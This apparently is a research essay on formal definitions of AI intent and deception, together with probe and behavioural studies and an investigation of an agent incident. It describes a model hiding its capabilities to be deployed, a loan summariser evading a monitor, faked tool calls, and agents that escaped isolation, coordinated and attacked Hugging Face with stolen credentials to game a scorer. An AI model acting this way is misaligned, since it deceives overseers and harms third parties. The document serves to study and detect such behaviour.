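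Ward and colleagues do not apply their definition inside a network, so its application to H and all results about H below are new and unpublished. When the decision is at A, the command is the choice itself, and the graph allows the sorter to intend values of X and U. Moving the decision to H also puts the command A on the path to U, so the sorter can intend its own output. If H copies S and the readout copies H, the alternative of keeping H at 0 earns 0.5. Guaranteeing command 1 for fragile parcels when the conveyor works raises this to 0.95, which exceeds 0.9. The sorter therefore intends the command as a means to the belt.

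Moving the decision upstream from A to H never removes a variable from the list of possible intentions, because any path from A through an outcome to U can be extended back to H. But the graph only determines which intentions are possible, so an outcome judged intended at A may be judged unintended at H, or the reverse.

### Reading intention from behaviour

To apply the inequality, an observer must know the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world, which are rarely known for a real system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which treats the system as a policy oracle. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would adopt a different policy were that outcome guaranteed, again with the smallest sets of outcomes and settings. Because this definition does not require a utility, anything that adapts may count as having intent. Ward and colleagues consider the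 definition more appropriate the more closely the system fits the model of a rational agent.

By their Theorem 14, the two definitions agree when the system chooses the best policy after every intervention and follows π instead of the alternative only if π earns strictly more. The proof relies on the fact that holding outcomes at the values they have under π doesn't change what π earns. If the alternative now earns at least as much, the system switches, either because the alternative is better or because the system breaks ties in its favor. If the alternative still earns less, the system stays with π. So the policy changes exactly when the inequality holds.

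When policies tie, Theorem 14 needs the current policy to come last, whereas Kenton and colleagues require only some fixed order among equally good policies in *Discovering Agents*. Suppose the sorter's conveyor never slips. Copying earns 1, and sending everything to belt 0 also earns 1 once somebody guarantees belt 1 for fragile parcels. If copying comes first in the fixed order, the sorter keeps copying, and the behavioural definition misses an intention that the inequality detects. A small penalty for acting would also make the sorter switch. If command 1 used energy worth 0.01, for example, copying would earn only 0.995. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and the effort of watering gives her a reason to stop if they are certain to grow anyway.

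The theorem also assumes that the observer and the agent share a model of the world. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It earns 1 if the evaluator deploys it and −1 if not. The system thinks the evaluator sees only its report and rejects highly capable systems, but the evaluator already knows its capabilities and is testing its honesty.

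We can work out a verdict for each model from their numbers. In the system's model, always reporting low capabilities earns 1 and honesty earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Guaranteeing deployment of the highly capable system raises honesty to 1, so the system intends to get deployed by hiding its capabilities. In the evaluator's model, hiding earns 0.8 and honesty earns 1. The inequality holds with nothing guaranteed, so the smallest set is empty and the system intends nothing. An observer who used the true model would therefore miss the intention. Behaviour is limited evidence even for an observer with a good model of how a system sees the world, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives general bounds on what can be inferred from it.

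### Moving the decision from A to H

For outcomes in the world, such as the belt a parcel reaches, H and A give the same verdict under four conditions:

1. H affects the world only through A.
2. The readout is fixed. A depends on H alone, and always in the same way.
3. H can produce, through the readout, every output rule that counts as an alternative at A, and the alternatives considered at H produce no others.
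4. When several rules for H are equally good, the network always takes the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The inequality gives the same verdict under either description because any rule for H leads to the same command, in every setting, as the output rule that the readout produces from it. Everything in the world then takes the same values. The policy in use and each alternative therefore score the same under either description, with or without guaranteed outcomes. Since the two descriptions also have matching alternatives, the same sets of world outcomes satisfy the inequality, and the same sets are smallest.

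When the decision is at H, the experimenter can also guarantee the command, A. This adds no intentions about the world, because guaranteeing A in a given setting changes expected utility by exactly as much as guaranteeing U in that setting, and the experimenter can guarantee U in both graphs.

The behavioural definition also needs the fixed order. Two rules for H that lead to the same commands always do equally well, whatever the experimenter guarantees, so a network with a fixed order never uses the one later in the order. H's rule therefore changes only if the commands change. The converse also holds, because the readout is fixed. Under these conditions, an experimenter who watches only the output loses no information about intentions towards the world.

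### Four ways to get different verdicts

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the verdicts to agree. In each of the following cases, breaking one condition makes the verdicts disagree. The conveyor is perfectly reliable in every case, and half the parcels are fragile unless otherwise stated.

**H also writes to a memory.** Suppose H = 1 sets a memory that prompts the staff to fetch padding. A suitable belt is worth 1, and padding for a fragile parcel is worth another 2. Copying S earns 3 for a fragile parcel and 1 for a sturdy one, or 2 on average. The alternative is to give 0 every time, at H or A.

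| Guaranteed for fragile parcels | H always 0 | A always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| belt 1 | 1 | 2 |
| padding | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| belt 1 and padding | 2 | 2 |

The alternative has to reach 2. With the decision at A, guaranteeing the belt is enough to do that, and the network cannot intend the padding because the command doesn't affect the padding. With the decision at H, reaching 2 requires guaranteeing both the belt and the padding, so the network intends both, just as Alice intended all three benefits of her donation.

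This case matters for language models because later positions in a transformer can use the activations behind a token directly, as well as the token itself. If A is only the next token, many activations can influence the later text without passing through A. Taking the whole response as A prevents this, unless the system also stores activations for later use or sends them to another program.

**The readout cannot express an alternative.** Suppose the machine accepts a third command, "hold", which leaves the parcel for a person to handle tomorrow, but the sorter's readout never gives it. A parcel is worth 1 if it stays undamaged and another 1 if it leaves today. It stays undamaged on a suitable belt or in a person's hands. Copying S earns 2. With the decision at A, holding every parcel earns 1, and guaranteeing departure today raises this to 2, so the network intends the parcels to leave today.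 With the decision at H, the parcels leave today under every available rule, so the network can't intend it. The right answer depends on which rules count as ones the network "could have followed instead". For a trained network whose readout nobody will change, H's shorter list seems more accurate. If the same training process could also have produced a readout that holds parcels, A's longer list is reasonable.

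Random sampling can cause the same kind of disagreement. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) discusses a language model that plays an investment manager, trades on inside information and then reports to its boss. The model may score admitting the trade higher than denying it, but the random draw can still produce a denial. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for the mistake of reading such a denial as the model's preference.

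Suppose the model denies the trade 20% of the time and earns 1 whenever the boss stays unaware. Ward and colleagues allow random policies by giving the agent a private random number, so with the decision at A, the policy is "deny 20% of the time". This policy earns 0.2, and always admitting earns 0. Guaranteeing the boss's ignorance in the runs where the model denied the trade raises the value of always admitting to 0.2, so the model intended the boss's ignorance in those runs. Now suppose the decision is at H, which records only which report has the higher score, and the sampler chooses the other report one time in five. Favouring denial would earn 0.8, which beats 0.2 with nothing guaranteed, and no rule at H makes the model always admit, so under this placement the model intended nothing.

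If H is the full list of probabilities instead, the model can again choose always to admit the trade, and the first verdict returns. Shkolnikov holds that the order of the scores is what counts. The behavioural definition suggests a more informative check, which is to tell the model that the boss will stay unaware whatever it reports and see whether the 20% changes. If the errors come from the sampler, the rate would stay the same. Shkolnikov proposes a related comparison with runs in which the model made no trade, so that falsely admitting one would gain nothing. A model that favours falsehoods in both kinds of run has some other reason for them.

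**Part of the input reaches A without passing through H.** A motion sensor detects a worker on the belt in one round out of ten. Its signal goes straight to the readout, which then gives the command "stop" whatever H is. In the other nine rounds, a suitable belt is worth 1. A round with a worker on the belt is worth 0 if the belt stops and −10 if it moves. The network's output rule earns 0.9 on average. With the decision at A, ignoring the sensor would earn 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If the worker's safety were guaranteed, ignoring the sensor would also earn 0.9, so the network intends to keep the worker safe. With the decision at H, the readout keeps the worker safe under every rule, so H can't intend it.

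A bypass is harmless if H receives the same information and can compensate for it. For example, if the notice N about the belts reaches both H and the readout, the readout might reverse H whenever N is 1. H can still produce any output rule by taking the opposite of the desired output whenever N is 1.

**H has more values than A.** Let H take the values 0, 1 and 2, and let the readout map 0 to command 0 and both 1 and 2 to command 1. Suppose an experimenter guarantees that the warehouse lights stay on, and suppose H's value for fragile parcels shifts from 1 to 2 for no reason.

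| Lights | H for sturdy | H for fragile | Commands | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as usual | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| guaranteed | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

With the decision at A, nothing has changed, and the network did not intend the lights to stay on, but with the decision at H, the policy has changed, so by the behavioural definition the network did intend it. A fixed order would have prevented this policy change. Without one, the spare value also prevents Theorem 14 from applying, because a rule can't do strictly better than another rule that gives the same commands.

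Real activations are continuous, so almost every rule for H has countless others nearly identical to it. It therefore makes sense to count values of H as the same if the readout maps them to the same output. In practice, this means applying the readout to the values that H's old and new rules produce before checking whether the policy has changed.

### When H and A are both decisions

Ward and colleagues define their terms only for models with one decision and leave models with more decisions to future work. They consider one decision enough for supervised learning and for choosing a policy in many sequential problems. The restriction excludes the parcel sorter in which both parts can adapt, because that graph has two decisions.

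The simplest remedy is to treat the two rules as one policy, since Foxabbott and colleagues define an agent's policy as the set of rules for all its decisions. But four rules for the first part and four for the readout make 16 pairs, which produce only four output rules. For example, "copy, copy" and "invert, invert" give the same commands, yet switching between them would count as a change of policy and therefore as a sign of intent, just like the shift from 1 to 2 above. Comparing the resulting commands avoids this problem but makes A the decision again.

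Hammond and colleagues instead judge one decision at a time and hold the policies for the others fixed. When both parts of the sorter copy, each intends fragile parcels to reach belt 1, and the first part also intends the command. However, their definition, adapted from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, keeps the requirement that the outcome be the best one possible, so Ward and colleagues' objections to that requirement still apply. Combining Ward and colleagues' inequality with one-at-a-time judgements seems feasible, but neither paper does this.

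A behavioural test with two decisions must also specify which decision the guarantee is visible to, as the partly visible interventions of Mishra and colleagues allow. Suppose that command 1 carries a penalty of 0.01 and that an experimenter guarantees that every parcel reaches its suitable belt. If the guarantee is visible only to the readout, the readout switches to command 0 and the first part keeps copying. If it is visible only to the first part, the first part switches to 0 and the readout keeps copying. The test would therefore attribute intent to whichever part the guarantee was visible to.

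Theorem 14 assumes optimal behaviour, which may not exist. A single agent that owned both H and A would lack sufficient recall, because the rules for the two depend on each other. Hammond and colleagues describe a game in which a player has the same problem. The player makes two decisions without being able to coordinate them and loses 2 whenever they differ, while an opponent tries to exploit any predictable choice. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing the first option in each decision. The opponent can exploit the player unless p + q = 1. The player also needs its decisions to match more often than they differ, which would then require (2p − 1)² < 0. This is impossible, so no pair of separately random rules is stable. A sorter without an opponent doesn't have this problem, but a network that negotiates or plays games might.

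### Deception adds a question about belief

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, defines deception in terms of intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T has a false belief about the proposition;
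- S does not believe the proposition.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Their example is a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees what S does and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

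The paper doesn't give the expected utilities, but they confirm the intention. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Retreating when weak, the honest policy, provokes an attack and earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If T were certain not to attack a weak S, honesty would earn 3, more than always defending, so S intends to prevent that attack. When S is weak, T acts as though S were strong and would have attacked if it had seen the truth, so T has a false belief. S defends whatever its type, so its action doesn't respond to the proposition "S is strong". By the test above, S therefore doesn't believe that proposition, and all three conditions hold.

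If S is a network, where its decision is placed affects each of these conditions differently. T's decision is an outcome in the world for S, so the four agreement conditions determine whether H and A give the same verdict on the intention. T's false belief depends on what T does and on the facts, not on where S's decision is placed. S's own belief depends directly on the placement, and can change with it even when all four agreement conditions hold.

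In one example, a network reports whether parcels are intact or damaged. Ninety per cent are intact, and the network's camera misses a quarter of all damage. A clerk ships parcels reported as intact and holds the rest. The network earns 1 for each parcel shipped, and it always reports "intact". Compared with always reporting "damaged", which earns 0, the network intends every shipment. Its internal variable H is 0 if the camera shows an intact parcel and 1 if it shows damage. The readout reports "intact" in both cases and would report "damaged" only if H were 2.

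| Parcel | Share | Deception, decision at A | Deception, decision at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 90% | no | no |
| damaged, camera shows damage | 7.5% | yes | yes |
| damaged, camera misses it | 2.5% | yes | no |

In the last row, all the network's evidence indicates that the parcel is intact. But its report would have been the same if it had seen damage, so at the output it doesn't count as believing anything about the parcel, and the report is deceptive under the definition. At H, the network does believe that the parcel is intact, because H would have been 1 if it had seen damage. The verdict at H seems right, since it makes the report an honest mistake by a network that would have lied if it had known about the damage.

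But changing H between 0 and 1 does not affect the report, so that difference records what the camera showed and is not part of the choice. The published definition reads both belief and intention from one decision node. This example suggests testing for intention at the variable that carries the choice and looking for belief in an activation that represents the facts. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also suggests this separation, since it requires both an output that misrepresents information known to the system and an intent to mislead.

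The same difficulty arises when deception is defined without intention. *AI Deception* (2025) uses a functional definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it systematically gives its receiver false beliefs that lead to actions in the sender's favour. This definition avoids the question of where the sender's choice is, but it also requires the induced belief to conflict with what the sender believes. For the parcels whose damage the camera missed, anyone applying the definition still has to decide whether to look for the network's belief in its report or in H.

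## What do experiments show when internal and behavioural signs of intent are compared?

Ward and colleagues also tested their behavioural definition of intent on two game-playing agents and the language model GPT-4. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change the agent's policy. The tests measured only behaviour, but the result of one, a translation request, has two possible explanations that differ in what happened inside the model.

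### Tests of behaviour alone

In the standard version of the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of the level and collects a coin that is always at the right end. Di Langosco and co-authors found that an agent trained on this version had learned to reach the end of the level and ignored coins in other places. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent was trained on levels with coins in many places. With a coin directly in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

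For the agent that ignored coins, Ward and colleagues' evidence shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. A full test would guarantee every smallest set of outcomes that includes the coin, which they consider infeasible. The conclusion about the coin-seeking agent depends on treating the coin's position, like notices in a prompt, as a fact about how the world works rather than as an ordinary input.

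In the GPT-4 tests, the experimenters guaranteed outcomes by adding a sentence to the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek medical attention.

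In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. When its instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", so by this test it intended the intermediate step too. Ward and colleagues count any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy, although they note that replies can depend on the prompt in subtle ways.

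### The translation request

A user asked GPT-4 to translate dangerous instructions from French into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the thing described, GPT-4 refused. GPT-4 changed its behaviour when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive application of the definition of intent implies that it had intended to give the user that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the added sentence named it. In that case, GPT-4 would not have intended to pass on dangerous knowledge. They compare this to the story of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The second explanation is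 that GPT-4 may have recognised what the text was about from the start, and the explicit mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Ward and colleagues think the original outcome may have been intentional if this second explanation is right.

The added sentence guaranteed the outcome, but it also named the subject. A further prompt could name the subject without claiming that the user already knew about it. If GPT-4 refused that request as well, naming the subject would be enough to explain the refusal, and the original result would not be evidence of intent. But this control would not show whether GPT-4 had recognised the text in the first place, since both explanations predict a refusal.

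An internal measurement could test whether a model represents an instruction as dangerous before it replies. This experiment is a proposal, not a published study, and would need a model whose activations researchers can access. Researchers would train a probe to separate dangerous from harmless instructions, using other texts in several languages so that the probe cannot rely on particular words. They would then read the probe at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and run an interchange intervention on the activation it reads.

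| Measurement | If the model had not recognised the text | If the model had recognised it and weighed its goals differently |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading, original request | harmless | dangerous |
| Probe reading, with the added sentence | dangerous | dangerous |
| Original request, with the activation replaced by its value under the added sentence | refuses | still translates |

A third possibility is that the activation carries the information that the text is dangerous, but the rest of the network doesn't use it when translating. Similarly, Claude continued a Spanish passage in Spanish even after researchers had swapped out its internal direction for "Spanish". If the network ignores the information in this way, a "dangerous" reading on the original request would show that the information was available, but not that the model had used it in its decision.

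Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. When they gave it a less plausible persona from a test of honesty and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. Simple obedience doesn't seem to explain the difference, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect as "You are Qwen". They conclude that the prompt probably changed what the model believed, so its false claim to be Qwen may have been honest.

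### Asking the model whether it meant its words

Researchers can also ask a system what it intended. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the answer depends on the model's earlier activations. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said, correctly, that they had not meant to say it.

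Lindsey then added a vector representing "bread" to the activations from before the forced word, while the model read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word significantly less often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer disowned the word. Adding a vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the correct vector after the forced word. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed it more weakly.

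Lindsey chose the word himself, so he knew that the model had not intended it. The vector therefore made the model claim an intention it never had, which shows that an activation can cause a report of intention. It does not show that the same activation causes the model's words when nobody interferes, since the forced word was the same with and without the vector. This intention is also simpler than the one Ward and colleagues define, because Lindsey asked the model whether it planned to say a word, not what it hoped to achieve by saying it.

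It is also not certain that the model consulted a stored plan. It might instead have worked out afresh which word the sentence would have suggested, and the added vector could have distorted that calculation too. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector had not overwritten the text, but it may have had a subtler effect. He regards these abilities as highly unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4 and 4.1 had to notice and name an injected concept, and they succeeded only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength.

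A thought experiment from Shkolnikov shows how a report of an earlier choice can be wrong without any injection. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number. Suppose the model generates everything before the final answer without randomness, so every run reaches that point in the same state. If the final answer is then sampled at random, different runs can give different numbers, although no run had settled on its own number beforehand. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice. This objection applies less to Lindsey's experiment, because changing the activations from before the forced word changed the answer, while changing later ones did not.

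### Who decides which examples are deceptive?

Research on detecting deception has produced most of the direct comparisons between activations and behaviour. To train or test a detector, researchers need examples in which they already know the intent. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) told a model to be honest or dishonest about simple facts, used those instructions as labels, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They aimed to detect the intent to lie and not only the lie. But later tests found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, so they may partly be detecting the difference between factual and creative writing.

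Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the labelled examples needed for a proper test. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A stick insect is not, because it misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may not be either, since it may only have learned that whining opens doors.

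To distinguish the dog from the poker player, one has to change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably acting from habit. This test is close to the adaptation test for a decision. A label based on a single false statement is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal its criterion, or acquired a reflex for writing critically about certain people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries would look the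 same either way.

Role-play also makes it harder to judge whether a model intends to deceive. In an example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a guard with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its answer as fiction, describing the guard's posture and voice. MASK's procedure would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The same doubt applies to the simulated insider trader that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, because the prompt gives the model a persona and a company to work for.

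Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be meant to deceive. In an early version of another dataset, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, claimed to be building a weapon, and demanded a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. If the aim had been to make the user believe the wrong answer, the model would not have added the explanation.

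If the model writes out its reasoning, the text may include an explicit plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good labels for current models. But this method labels every unspoken deception as honest, so a probe trained on the resulting dataset may learn to recognise talk of deception instead of deception itself.

### How far probes and behaviour agree

The 2026 studies report high scores for separating deceptive from honest behaviour, but many individual cases are still misclassified. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on runs in which Google's Gemini used tools under pressure. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs judged to contain falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A probe that combined falsification with concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

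Even a 2% rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If a run has 30 neutral turns and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. (This calculation is not in *AgentDecept*.)

The researchers replayed Gemini's runs through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe therefore measures the internal state of an observer. The result shows that a model reading the transcript computes something related to falsification. It cannot show what Gemini intended, and GLM's activations cannot have caused Gemini's behaviour.

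*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) comes closer to testing cause, because it changed the activations of the acting agent. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between honest and deceptive training runs and added the resulting direction at every layer, but only in runs whose activations indicated that deception was likely. Without the intervention, 216 of 264 such runs were deceptive, so the internal warning and the behaviour disagreed in the other 48 (18%). With the intervention, 121 of the 216 deceptive runs became honest (56.0%) and 7 became invalid.

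This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour. As with the steering of tool calls, it is weaker evidence that the direction caused the original behaviour, because the intervention acted on every layer and continued while the agent wrote.

*Rift* (2026) reports the opposite result for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One direction separated lies from honest answers with a score of 0.93, but adding it did not make the model tell coherent lies about facts it knew, and subtracting it from deceptive answers restored the truth in none of eight cases. With so few cases, a method that worked 30% of the time would fail in all eight about 6% of the time. Still, the result agrees with what Taufeeque and colleagues found in Sokoban for the player's own direction.

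Internal and behavioural signs of intent disagree most clearly in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), which compares two models with equally hostile behaviour. A probe for deceptive intent, applied before the model writes anything, flags one of them at a high rate but gives readings for the other that are close to those of an honest model. The probe was trained on yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It may therefore detect whether a model represents its own behaviour as dangerous, and a model can aim at harm without representing its behaviour that way.

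Tasks with a known right answer may give better labels. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses games in which, for example, a guide directs an explorer through a maze or an adviser recommends an investment. The environment determines whether the advice was misleading, so no judge has to interpret the text. The study looks for the sentence in the model's reasoning that commits it to deceiving, then computes a steering direction for selected attention heads from their activations during that sentence. This locates the choice in time more precisely than averaging over whole runs. The label still describes the advice rather than the motive, so the possibility that a guide misread the map would need to be ruled out separately.

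Access to activations doesn't always help in practice either. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes mixed results from earlier comparisons between activation-based and text-only monitors. For instance, probes did at least as well as text-only monitors at recognising dishonest answers to unsafe requests, but activation-based tools did not improve an automated auditor's performance.

None of the studies discussed here applies a formal definition of intention to an internal variable. Shkolnikov comes closest, because he measures preference in the token scores. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, he found deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that others had proposed for it, but also cases in which changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for deceiving. In those cases the model responded to a change in consequences, which probes cannot reveal when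 the situation stays the same. However, he defines deceit in words rather than formally, and the token scores are the last thing the network computes. To apply Ward and colleagues' definition to an earlier activation, a researcher would have to guarantee the outcome the lie was meant to secure and see whether the rule that determines the activation changed.

### Inferring motive after the Hugging Face attack

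Investigators of a real incident can use only the evidence that remains. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

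METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) asked why they did it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Neither source contains activations. For 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, AI analysts tagged every motive that seemed to appear in the transcript:

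| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The analysts, which were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other runs. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. It also found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of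 the attackers were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The chains of thought may be more candid than the rest of the record. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. But the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. Even candid reasoning can be inaccurate, because it can justify a choice that something else produced, as the steering of tool calls showed.

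The agents' actions provide some evidence of their motives that doesn't depend on what they wrote about them. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. If they had wanted only the flag, they could have submitted it and stopped. Instead, they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer, because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained the flag. By the logic of the behavioural definition, the flag was not a sufficient reason for what they did, which fits METR's conclusion that the attack was mainly about the scorer.

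A direct test would be to tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether they still attack. METR could not have run this test on the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted access to it. If OpenAI restored access, its researchers could also replay the transcripts through the same model and record its activations, which would avoid the main weakness of replaying Gemini's runs through GLM. Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, so the replay would be imperfect. The researchers would also need labels other than the motives tagged in the chains of thought, or their probe might learn only to recognise what the agents had already written. They could get these labels by running agents with the corrected description of the scorer and noting which ones still attack.
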